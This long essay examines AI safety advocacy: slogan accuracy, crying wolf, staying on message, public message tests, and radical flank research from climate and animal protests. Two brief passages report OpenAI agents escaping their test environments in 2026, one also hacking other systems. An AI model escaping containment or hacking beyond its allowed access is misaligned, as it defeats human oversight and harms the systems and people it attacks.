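Elmore's announcement called Meta's most advanced models "fundamentally unsafe". One commenter objected that the models of 2023 were far less dangerous than the systems AI safety researchers worry about. "Unsafe" could mean that a chatbot sometimes says bad things or that it might escape human control, and readers might think the protest was about the former. The commenter advised Elmore to say she opposed Meta's policy of releasing weights because of what later models might be able to do.

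Elmore answered that people could already misuse the current models and that releasing later ones would be more dangerous. The commenter called this a motte and bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The commenter expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm, and feared that in five or ten years every proposal to reduce existential risk would come with a history of false alarms.

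One campaigner who had worked in animal advocacy thought this much precision was wasted on a protest. Most of the public would conclude only that Meta's AI work was bad, and that was enough to put pressure on the company. The campaigner had won detailed policies with much vaguer protests, and thought exact wording mattered more when drafting laws or negotiating with companies. Ignoring the harms of current models might even backfire, because journalists could accuse the protesters of using extinction as a distraction.

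The campaigner is probably right about passers-by, but the objection was about people with longer memories. A lobbyist who wants to discredit a bill in 2030 can quote an announcement from 2023. Being accurate would also have been easy, since "don't release the weights" is as short as "your models are unsafe". Nobody has linked a catastrophe to the Llama models of 2023, so the critic's judgement of them looks sound. There is less evidence of the feared baggage. No one seems to have used the Meta announcement against a bill, though only three of the five or ten years have passed.

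The announcement also accused Meta of calling its models open source when they did not qualify. A commenter argued that if Meta gave in and made them fully open, onlookers would think the company had responded sensibly, and would be baffled when the protesters came back a week later to complain that things were now worse. Elmore agreed that the point was too subtle for a protest, wrote "I am learning!", and removed it where she could. The protest went ahead with a message that a few friendly critics had improved.

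### How much a slogan can leave out

Some weeks later, the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had carried a sign reading "Careful Now" at the Meta protest because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. He thought any given policy had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, so shouting for one felt almost dishonest. Activists in general struck him as people who yell oversimplified things as loudly as they can.

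Elmore replied that a good slogan gives up specificity but stays correct. "Pause AI" leaves out how long the pause should last and who would enforce it, but someone who wants a particular kind of pause can still say it truthfully. She added that the audience takes away an even more general message, that AI is dangerous and there is a solution that doesn't involve building it.

Elmore's distinction can be applied by checking whether a person's full view implies the slogan. If it does, the slogan is merely vague. For example, "I want training of the most powerful systems to stop until someone can show they are safe" implies "I want a pause". Her critic on the forum was right by her own standard, because "later models may be catastrophically dangerous" does not imply "Meta's current models are fundamentally unsafe".

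Vagueness can also hide a disagreement. When another participant worried that people might take "Pause AI" to mean stopping all AI, including narrow systems that save lives, Elmore said she thought she did mean pausing development and deployment. She wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe, instead of critics having to prove them dangerous. Miles thought most AI was good and society's ordinary methods could cope with it, and he wanted a special approach only for artificial general intelligence. jacobjacob suggested "Pause Frontier AI" or "Pause God-like AI". Elmore liked the second but warned that extra qualifiers give people more to misunderstand.

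She had reason to worry about that. She had thought the core message at Meta, that the company should not share its model weights, was simple. Some people found the tone too activist, and others found it too technical. One person on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly denying foreign companies' ability to build equally powerful models. Precise wording evidently does not protect a campaigner from hostile readers, but it does help her answer them.

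Miles also worried that campaigners might choose a phrase because it persuades people, forget why they chose it, and end up believing the distorted version. Elmore thought people could switch between speaking persuasively and speaking precisely, and said her critics seemed to fear that a single lapse would ruin their ability to think. Neither had evidence beyond their own experience. Miles's concern is easier to understand given some of Elmore's other remarks. She said she was not very worried if people came away with a picture of AI biased towards danger, because she could only communicate so much and the warning was her priority.

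### Crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that the villagers ignore him when a wolf does come. A false alarm therefore does its harm later, when a warning is true and people most need to believe it. When many people are giving warnings, one person's false alarm may also hurt the credibility of others.

A campaign group can lose most of its credibility after two confident predictions fail. Suppose a legislator's aide thinks a group is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful groups' firm predictions fail 20% of the time while careless groups' fail 80% of the time. After one failed prediction, the aide should put the chance that the group is careful at 20%, and after two failures at about 6%.

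Groups lose much less credibility over a failed forecast if they stated it as a probability. Suppose one group puts the chance of catastrophe this decade at 10%, its critics put it at zero, and the aide begins by thinking each side equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens, the aide should still give the group a 47% chance of having been right. Miller of PauseAI UK has used a figure of this kind. But the arithmetic assumes that listeners remember the number, and many will remember only that someone from PauseAI said everyone was going to die.

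Activists also can't build a record of correct forecasts by warning of extinction, because they can only point to years in which it didn't happen, and nobody would be left to give them credit if it did. They can make up for this by predicting smaller things that people can check, such as AI agents breaking out of test environments, which OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. A group that had forecast such escapes, and had kept a public list of its forecasts including the wrong ones, would have a track record to show the aide.

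The demand for accuracy is therefore reasonable, and activists can meet it without protesting less. Insiders who demand accuracy should be willing to name the false claim, as Elmore's critic did, because activists can't tell what to correct from a general complaint that they exaggerate.

### Keeping to one cause

A 2026 LessWrong post describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it. Between appearances, she posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people begin to wonder how real the threat can be if she has time for other issues, and they start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

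The post objects to "hobby politics", its term for publicly sharing opinions on immigration, the Middle East, feminism or housing. Each such opinion pushes away people who disagree and reduces the credibility that the whole movement shares. The author accepts that AI safety campaigns have to be political, because they ask governments for licensing rules and treaties.

The main evidence is the history of climate politics in the United States. Climate campaigners had a nearly universal message, but the subject still became partisan. The author blames industries that spent decades and billions making climate action look left-wing, and campaigners who helped them by taking a position on every other cause of the day. But the post doesn't separate the two influences, and if the industries' money was mainly responsible, silence about other causes would have achieved little. One commenter objected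 that the partisan split is less clear than the post implies, because prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, divide about evenly on climate action.

Another commenter thought AI safety had already been too wary of the left. The commenter argued that people who worried about AI but lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives went to work for AI companies and helped them race. A defender of the post replied that Republicans were in power and that several of them, including Hawley and Blackburn, were seriously worried about AI. The defender's argument is stronger, at least for groups that lobby Congress, because campaigners who want a law soon can't dismiss either party.

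A former physicist who works on messaging at ControlAI made a similar case on the same forum early in 2026. The author argued that an influencer's audience cares about the influencer's opinions in general, while a professional's audience wants expertise on one subject. The author counted people who speak publicly about AI risk, including spokespeople for protest groups, as professionals. The post's example is a scandal about alpine worms, invented to avoid starting a real quarrel. If an AI expert named Steve denounces the worms, he loses his pro-worm followers and changes nobody's mind about worms. When he later approaches a pro-worm politician, AI lobbyists can use the denunciation against him and his colleagues.

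The post's real example is a public conversation between Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. Hinton alluded to the invasion of the US Capitol to illustrate how an AI could do harm by persuasion alone. Sanders paused for a long time, said "okay" and changed the subject, though he probably agreed. The author thinks Sanders was trying to stop a useful witness from damaging his own credibility. This interpretation is plausible, though an awkward silence is weak evidence for it.

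One reader replied that experts who stay in their lane have little influence now, and that audiences guess their politics anyway. Another pointed out that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had attacked effective altruism by name about an hour before the post appeared, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The author blamed experts who had strayed into partisan politics. This answer is weak because the dispute was about limits that Anthropic wanted on military use of its own AI, which shows that people can make political enemies even if they speak only about AI.

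Both posts are aimed at well-known experts at least as much as at marchers. The asteroid post points doubtful readers to the social media accounts of leading figures in AI safety, many of whom are insiders. PauseAI US already follows much of the advice by keeping its message bipartisan and vetting volunteers. An organisation can vet the people who speak for it but can't control who brings a homemade sign to a public march, and Leicht doubts that a growing movement could stick to its message at all.

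### Coalitions and other harms from AI

A call for "focus" can mean asking a campaign to drop subjects unrelated to AI, such as housing policy, or to drop other concerns about AI, such as jobs, children and copyright. A campaign loses nothing by dropping the first kind, but it could lose most of its potential members by dropping the second. Miles gave the best argument for dropping the second kind anyway. Opponents must answer or ignore a single strong claim, but if a campaigner makes three claims, they can answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore granted that this happens in arguments but doubted that it happens in advocacy, where different reasons for a pause may each bring in different people.

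The climate movement's experience also supports her view. Transformer reported that climate campaigners gained from tying long-term danger to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements with the research group Social Change Lab, drew the lesson that a movement needs diverse strategies and tactics. Requiring everyone to repeat the same few sentences would work against that diversity.

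Stop the AI Race's July 2026 march in San Francisco united a wide coalition behind one narrow request, the conditional promise to pause. One commenter on the asteroid post described the campaign as a joint action with the left, which the commenter thought AI safety was otherwise right to avoid. But marchers could support the request whatever else they believed, and the request itself drew Robin Sloan.

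The organisers of a march in London did not fully agree on what to demand. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march, held with Pull the Plug, a great success for uniting people worried about AI ethics with people worried about AI safety, who had long been at odds, and reports equal numbers from each group. Such alliances let other movements describe the event in their own terms. A participant wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* that the message of a London march fitted that group's three demands, which are to tell the truth, act now and decide together through bodies such as citizens' assemblies. A Conservative MP who read this might well conclude that worrying about AI was an Extinction Rebellion cause.

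To get round this problem, Miles suggested in 2023 that proud Luddites should have their own organisation, so that he could disagree with them in public without attacking people whose claims he accepted. There were so few activists then that one group had to speak for everybody, but that excuse is weaker now. PauseAI UK can join a mixed march one month and hold its own march for a pause in another, as it did in November, and people can look at its own march to see what it stands for.

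### Whether to lead with extinction

There is better evidence on disputes about tone than on those about accuracy or focus, because researchers have tested how the public responds to different messages. In March 2026, Social Change Lab published a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, which covered eleven AI harms. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act and offered them a real petition for AI regulation. In an earlier funding proposal on the site Manifund, the group had planned to measure both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

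Environmental harm scored highest on the lab's index of willingness to act, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. Over a quarter of the participants signed the petition. Of the emotions, only anger predicted action; fear did not. People were also more willing to act when a harm was happening now and when it threatened others they cared about.

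The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably expresses each harm relative to the strongest one. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The petition total combines readers of all the harm texts, so it can't show whether readers of the extinction text signed less often. If the lab divided its participants evenly, about 300 read about each harm. With groups of that size and a signing rate of around 25%, the rates for two harms would have to differ by about 7 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The finding about anger is weaker than the rest because the lab assigned texts at random but not emotions. People already inclined to act may have been angrier.

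In the trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. A policy advocate who discussed the trial on LessWrong guessed that people need to see how a catastrophe could happen before they worry about it. If so, the result is a reason to explain the danger better rather than stop mentioning it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe an American survey of 1,063 people, conducted for the Seismic Foundation on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall.

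| | Social Change Lab | Trippenbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,467 British adults | 1,063 people in the United States |
| Method | Random assignment to texts about AI harms | Repeated choice of the best and worst of four messages |
| Harms compared | 11 | 6 |
| Outcome | Willingness to act, and a real petition | Preference for one message over another |
| Strongest | Environment | Jobs |
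| Extinction | Last | Last |

Having to choose the best and worst messages makes people distinguish between them, which ordinary ratings often fail to do. The scores show how much stronger one message is than another, but not whether any of them would move people to act, because people have to pick a best and a worst even if all four messages would persuade them to sign a petition, or none appealed to them. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. Mental health did badly mainly because of one line about an AI therapist. Without that line, people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Different sentences about extinction might have scored differently too, although the researchers concluded that the theme mattered more than the wording.

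The abstract overstates the results when it says that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The subject came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Student-age volunteers who find it compelling may therefore be misjudging its appeal to their parents' generation more than its appeal to their friends.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. Their message test did not examine any of these explanations. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an awkward precedent for them because it moved opinion about nuclear war. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

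The two studies had different results on jobs, which ranked first in the American test but scored far below environmental harm in the British trial. Part of the reason may be that the American test had no environmental theme. Its focus groups also suggest that people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain. Such people would pick the jobs message as the most compelling and then do nothing, so polls about what worries people are a poor guide to what will bring them to a meeting.

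Extinction ranked at or near the bottom in both studies, which used different methods in different countries. That is decent evidence against opening with it when trying to recruit the general public. Still, in a University of Zurich experiment, headlines about catastrophic risk did increase fear of catastrophe, though participants remained much more worried about present problems such as bias and lost jobs.

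PauseAI UK's surge of new supporters in September 2026 followed the news about AI agents hacking companies. Alarm about extinction recruited people very well once they could connect it to something concrete. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a message that makes this connection. In July and August, focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions to statements about AI risk. The version that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finished with future catastrophe. A few focus groups can't show how large the effect is, but the result suggests that extinction may work better at the end of an argument than at the start.

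### What willingness to act leaves out

Most insiders who dislike alarming language worry about what officials will think of the field, so even a perfect measure of the public's willingness to act would not settle their complaint. Neither study surveyed officials; both measured whether members of the public might sign petitions or write letters. That matters to a legislator who counts letters, but it has no direct bearing on whether her aide trusts a briefing.

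A message can appeal to the public but not to politicians and their advisers, or the reverse. Environmental harm topped the British index, but a technical adviser who thinks complaints about AI's water use are overblown might trust a group less for leading with them. Extinction came last, yet ControlAI, with only three full-time staff, persuaded more than a hundred British politicians to back its statement on extinction risk. That figure leaves out any politicians who heard the pitch and decided the group was odd. Still, the message's low ranking with the public has clearly not prevented it from winning support in Parliament.

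The message studies did not test whether talk of extinction makes insiders less credible, so they don't support insiders who cite them as proof that it does. Researchers could test this directly by giving aides or civil servants the same briefing with different openings and asking whether they would take a second meeting, but no one seems to have done so.

People's willingness to act is also an imperfect guide to what they do. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial, run for Social Change Lab with about 3,500 British adults on a subject unrelated to AI. Three of the five ways of framing the issue made people more willing to act, but only one changed what they did, raising clicks through to a petition or a tool for contacting MPs by 2 percentage points. If AI messages work the same way, the gap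 between 100 and 14 on an index could make very little difference to how many people attend a meeting.

### Whether softer language misleads

Activists often reply that softened language deceives the public, because someone who thinks AI may kill everybody but talks only about jobs, since that message tests well, is hiding the reason for the campaign. A commenter on the Meta announcement added the practical objection that voters who hear only about moderate harms may get laws that protect them from those harms and do nothing about extinction. Miles was uncomfortable with slogans, but he called it "straightforward cowardice" to keep quiet about the danger in case AI companies disapproved, and he told people who did so to say what they believe.

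This reply is a good answer to a request that activists stop mentioning extinction, but not to a request that they mention it later, since a talk that begins with children and chatbots and ends with loss of control hides nothing. It also doesn't address the separate charge that alarm drives some listeners to extremes, because a true statement could do that too.

Activists cannot answer the demand for focus by appealing to honesty, because a campaigner who says nothing about immigration has misled nobody about AI. The demand for accuracy rests on the same principle as the activists' reply. If the public deserves to hear how dangerous campaigners think AI is, it also deserves to hear how sure they are and which systems they mean. By that principle, campaigners should not call a chatbot "fundamentally unsafe" when they really fear its successors, and Elmore's relaxed attitude to a picture biased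 towards danger is hard to defend.

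## What research on protest shows about radical and moderate groups

Insiders fear what sociologists call a negative radical flank effect, in which a movement's confrontational groups reduce support for its moderate ones. The effect can also be positive, increasing that support. Herbert Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* classifies groups as radical or moderate by how legitimate outside audiences find their aims, language and methods. PauseAI may therefore seem radical to a Senate aide who mostly meets think tanks, and moderate to a newspaper reader who has just learned about Stop AI.

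A radical group can help a moderate one through contrast. After reading about a group that throws stones at oil company staff, someone may see a second group that lobbies and holds rallies as reasonable by comparison. The radical group can also hurt the moderate one through assimilation, or guilt by association, when the reader sees both groups as the same kind and dislike of the stone-throwers spreads to the lobbyists. Both effects can happen in the same reader at once, in which case a survey measures only which was stronger.

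Haines developed the idea from the American civil rights movement. He found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations such as the NAACP in the 1960s as more radical ones became active. Historical evidence alone can't prove that the radicals caused this. The same pattern would appear if a group turned to extreme methods because a moderate rival was already winning the public's attention. Researchers have therefore run experiments.

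### How disruption affects the protesters and their cause

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on what they called extreme protest, meaning protest that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Participants read about campaigners for causes such as animal rights or a ban on abortion, who blocked highways or vandalised property in some versions and behaved more mildly in others. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its methods were more extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. They thought the extreme methods immoral, felt less connection with the protesters and so identified with them less.

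Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma*, a summary of the research, reports that protesters lost support even among people who shared their politics. Conservatives cooled towards anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic, and liberals cooled towards anti-Trump protesters who held up carloads of his supporters. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme methods, and they expected such methods to win public support. This is some evidence for the view of insiders who say that activists misjudge how they come across.

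*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports similar results from a larger experiment in France. It tested how 8,001 people, chosen to represent the French public, responded to four climate protests: a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax.

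Other researchers have found that people dislike the protesters without turning against their goals. Philippe Joly and his co-authors found that obstruction by climate activists was unpopular but did not significantly change support for their goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain, in which blockading a property and spray-painting it made people think worse of the activists but not of the wider climate movement.

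Disruptive protest looks more damaging when people are asked how it affects them than when its effect is tested. The University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* reports a survey in which 46% of respondents said that such protest made them less supportive of action on climate change, and 13% said it made them more supportive. Yet reminding some respondents of these protests before asking about climate change did not shift their beliefs about it. A legislator's aide who says that a blockade has put people off may be reporting sincere irritation that changes no one's position.

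Pause advocates have argued over this distinction too. The LessWrong post *Explaining the joke pausing is the way* responds to the common complaint of people who support a cause but can't stand its protesters' methods. It argues that these people have just approved of the only thing that matters, the cause. A commenter, citing research on the activist's dilemma, replied that they may have approved of the cause before the protest, perhaps more strongly. The commenter is right that one remark after a protest proves nothing, because it has to be compared with what people thought beforehand.

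Social Change Lab studied public opinion in April 2022, when the British climate group Just Stop Oil was blockading oil depots. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* reports three national polls of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and after most of the protests. In the last poll, 18% supported the protests and 56% opposed them, but support for climate policies had not fallen. The share of people willing to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, though chance could explain that rise.

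Experiments and polls may disagree partly because participants in an experiment read a short, neutral text about a protest, while the public learns about it from a favourite newspaper. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Attitudes* reports an experiment in which people saw different coverage of the same disruptive British protests. Coverage from the BBC and from activists' social media raised support for activism, and coverage from the Daily Mail lowered it.

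This research gives little support to criticism of PauseAI's marches. In most of these experiments, a peaceful rally is the mild alternative that makes a blockade look bad by comparison, so the activist's dilemma is not a good argument against a lawful march. The research is relevant to Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI. It provides little evidence about hunger strikes, which are extreme but obstruct nobody.

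### Whether moderate groups gain

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, studied how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Two of the three had also worked on the activist's dilemma. Their first experiment had 1,116 participants and was about animal rights; the second had 1,656 and was about climate change. All participants read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's methods and, separately, its demands, but kept the description of the second, moderate group the same. In the climate experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. It demanded either a 15-year phase-out of fossil fuels for cars and heating or an end to all fossil fuel use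 within one year.

People who had read about violent or destructive methods liked the moderate group slightly more than other participants did. In the climate experiment, their support for it averaged 73 on a 100-point scale, against 69 among the others, and they were also a little more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. The effect was small: if one person were picked at random from each side, the one who had read about the violent or destructive methods would support the moderate group more about 54 times in 100. The radical group lost more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, using extreme methods lowered support for the radical group by almost a full point on a seven-point scale, four times the moderate group's gain.

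Simpson and colleagues found that the first group's demands made almost no difference to how people saw the second. This matters for the pause dispute because PauseAI combines an ambitious demand with lawful methods. Activists sometimes say that asking for more makes insiders seem reasonable, and insiders complain that the same demand taints them. The finding gives little support to either claim. On this evidence, PauseAI's call for a pause should not make a think tank's testing bill look modest or make the think tank look mad.

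PauseAI also resembles the moderate groups in these experiments more closely than any insider does. Both moderate groups held demonstrations, and the animal rights group chanted outside company headquarters. Participants in the experiments did not read about a research institute that never protests. If Stop AI's blockades have a positive flank effect, PauseAI may be the main beneficiary.

The design also made contrast more likely, because participants read about the two groups one straight after the other. A newspaper reader might hear about a blockade in March and a policy institute in June. Simpson and colleagues say that a longer gap might favour assimilation. They found slight evidence of assimilation in the climate experiment, where the remaining effect of the radicals' methods was negative once they had allowed for participants' beliefs about how popular the moderate group was with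 other people.

Some attempts to repeat the result have succeeded and others have failed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed 485 participants invented newspaper articles about two student groups in a dispute over university catering. When one group was violent, support for the peaceful group increased. In a second experiment, with 455 participants and a dispute about fracking, violence reduced support for the radical group but did not increase support for the peaceful one. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found practically no difference.

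Kane's failure to detect an effect is weaker evidence than it seems. A study needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, and Kane had about 64. The French experiment provides stronger evidence. It found no sign that extreme protest helped a more moderate climate group, and it had about 1,600 people in each condition if its researchers divided participants evenly among the four protests and a comparison group.

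### The motorway blockade

The best-known evidence from a real protest comes from Social Change Lab, which learned in advance that Just Stop Oil would disrupt the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protest and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

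The United Nations held its annual climate summit at the same time, and news of it may have helped every climate group. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, so general interest in the climate can't be the whole explanation. This is a fair point, but people who followed climate news more closely that week would have seen both groups' names more often, and the survey could not rule this out. Asking about the two groups one after the other may also have created some of the contrast between them.

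Even taken at face value, the results attribute only part of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth to the blockade. The share of people who said they had heard of Just Stop Oil rose from 87% before the blockade to 92% afterwards. If the lab's estimates are in points on its survey scales, the average gain in awareness accounts for about a third of the average gain in support for Friends of the Earth. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive protest, gives a larger increase in support, from 50.4% to 53.7%. The lab reports those figures as support for Friends of the Earth's goals.

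There was also a weak trend towards polarisation. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies more, and those who didn't tended to support them less. Such a trend would matter to anyone trying to keep AI safety bipartisan.

### After the first reaction

Surveys taken days after a protest may measure anger that soon passes. In April 2023 the group Animal Rising got onto the course at the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. Researchers surveyed 1,997 people before the race and 1,720 after it, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* (Ostarek, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that people who knew more about the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals immediately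 afterwards. Six months later the link had disappeared, and Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports that this was true even of those who had reacted most strongly. General attitudes to animals improved over those months, but no evidence links the improvement to the protest.

A temporary backlash can still do damage if a committee votes before it fades. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* describes an experiment with 4,757 people who cared about animals more than average. Disruptive protests again did short-term harm, and the lab warned that this harm could compound when protests are frequent.

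Just Stop Oil kept going for three years, long enough for researchers to look for slower effects. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, counted British newspaper articles and found that the group got far more attention than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other climate groups that practise civil disobedience. Just Stop Oil wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, but the attention did not convey this demand well. Of 250 people the researchers surveyed in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. In The Guardian, a sympathetic paper, 19 of 27 articles stated the demand clearly in April 2022, but only 2 of 34 did in June 2023.

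Disruption can still put a subject on the agenda. Insulate Britain began protesting in September 2021, blocking roads to demand better-insulated homes. Energy Monitor reports that mentions of "insulation" in the British press doubled in the following months. The group's name probably helped, since reporters could not name the group without mentioning its policy. Stop AI and PauseAI have the same advantage. Berglund and colleagues found a similar link between coverage of Just Stop Oil and coverage of oil and gas licences, except in the months of heaviest coverage, when the press focused on the group itself.

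Their history also describes how the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, tried to discredit Labour by association in 2023. He called it the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because it opposed new oil and gas licences. Opinion moved against a ban on new licences that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, but by February 2025 supporters of a ban outnumbered opponents again. Labour came to power and kept its policy. The researchers conclude that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against climate policy, though ministers used it to justify tougher protest laws. They say "the jury is still out" on whether it helped or hurt the rest of the climate movement.

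The table compares the main findings. A dash means that the research did not cover an outcome or that its published summary leaves it out.

| Research | Protesters themselves | Moderate groups | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues, six experiments | Lost support | — | Lost support in five of six |
| French experiment, 8,001 people | Lost support | No gain | Lost support |
| Simpson and colleagues, two experiments | Lost support | Small gain | No change |
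| Dasch and colleagues, two experiments | Lost support in one | Gain in one | — |
| Social Change Lab, motorway survey | — | Small gain | No clear effect |
| Ostarek and colleagues, Grand National | — | — | Worse at first, no effect after six months |

If the association argument were right, the third column would show losses, but it shows none. This is fairly good evidence that disruption by one group doesn't usually turn the public against moderate groups in the same movement. Insiders can find better support in the last column. A testing bill depends on public concern about AI, so a blockade that makes people care less about the danger hurts the bill, even if they still trust the institute that drafted it.

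### The campaign against genetically modified crops

Activists need protest to change policy as well as avoid doing harm. A 2023 study on the Effective Altruism Forum examined one campaign that did change policy, the European movement against genetically modified crops. Its author had spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten more hours on the implications for AI. The author also disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

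Few Europeans knew or cared about genetically modified crops until the mid-1990s. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The first shipments had arrived in 1996, in the same month as the crisis over mad cow disease, and scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly a year later. Neither had anything to do with the crops, but campaigners were ready to use the alarm over both. National governments began to ban crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets took them off the shelves, and from 1999 the Union approved no new ones for several years.

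The campaign had a radical flank. Some activists occupied the headquarters of the biotechnology company Monsanto dressed as superheroes, and others destroyed crops in experimental fields. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because guarding them had become expensive. Mainstream environmental groups stayed on good terms with the crop-destroyers, and supermarkets and ministers still gave the mainstream groups what they wanted. This single case proves little, but it is some evidence against the view that a movement must disown its radicals before respectable people will deal with it.

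AI activists lack much of what helped that campaign. The crops offered shoppers almost nothing, while over a billion people use AI. No government thought it was competing to develop the best maize. European countries could act one at a time, and Green parties that shared the campaigners' aims sat in several governments. The author thought an AI pause unlikely in the short term mainly because activists had no such allies in power. The author also noted that the earlier campaigners had no friends inside Monsanto to offend, while AI safety advocates have many inside AI companies. Partly for that reason, the author advised against sabotaging chip production but suggested that activists consider disrupting prominent AI events.

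Campaigners won their moratorium even though, as the author acknowledged, their fears seem less well founded than fears about AI. An insider who cares about accuracy may find that more worrying than encouraging. The history best supports the activists' view that it helps to be organised before alarming news arrives.

### Whether the findings carry over to AI safety

People can contrast a radical group with a moderate one only if they know of both. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth has been well known for decades. Suppose instead that one person in ten has heard of Stop AI, one in ten has heard of a particular AI policy institute, and knowing of one doesn't make a person more likely to know of the other. Then only one person in a hundred can compare or confuse them. Social Change Lab itself suggested that the positive effect may work best in large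 movements whose factions are easy to tell apart.

Obscurity denies insiders the benefit but also protects them from most of the harm, because people who have never heard of an institute can't think worse of it after a blockade. Those who know both the institute and the group behind the blockade are mainly legislators' aides, journalists, funders and company staff, whom the studies of public opinion did not set out to sample. Their work may make them better than the public at telling the groups apart, but they may also be quicker to connect the groups because they know who used to work with whom.

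Shared funding makes it easier to link moderate groups to radical ones. Leicht had already doubted that contrast would work for a movement set up by AI safety's own funders. Simpson and colleagues give him some support, since they expect, though they did not test, that the benefit would shrink and perhaps turn into harm if opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were one. The closest example is the attack on Labour, which the party withstood, but voters had known Labour for a century, and a policy institute with ten staff would have a less established reputation to protect it.

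Opinions about AI may also be easier to change than opinions about the climate. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and observe that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue. According to the Stanford summary, extreme protest is unlikely to change minds about causes people have debated for decades, but more likely to change them about less-debated ones. By that reasoning, a blockade could harm AI safety more than it harmed climate policy, and a well-received march could help more.

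### An experiment on AI protest

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI protest, though one would not be hard to design. The message tests by Social Change Lab and by Trippenbach and colleagues varied what people read about AI's dangers, but not who was protesting or how.

Participants would first read one of four news reports. The first group's report would be unrelated to AI, the second's would cover a lawful march for a pause, and the third's would cover a blockade of an AI company. The fourth group would read about the same blockade and also learn that the protesters and a policy institute share a funder. Everyone would then read the same briefing from that institute in favour of outside testing. Comparing the second group with the first would show whether marches hurt insiders such as the institute. Comparing the fourth with the third would show whether a shared funder leads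 people to liken the institute to the protesters instead of contrasting the two. Half the participants should get the briefing two weeks later, because reading it right after the news report favours contrast.

For the general public, this would take around 6,400 people, 800 for each of the eight combinations, if the effects are as small as those Simpson and colleagues found. The questions should cover trust in the institute, support for the testing law and concern about AI, since protest might lower trust and raise concern.

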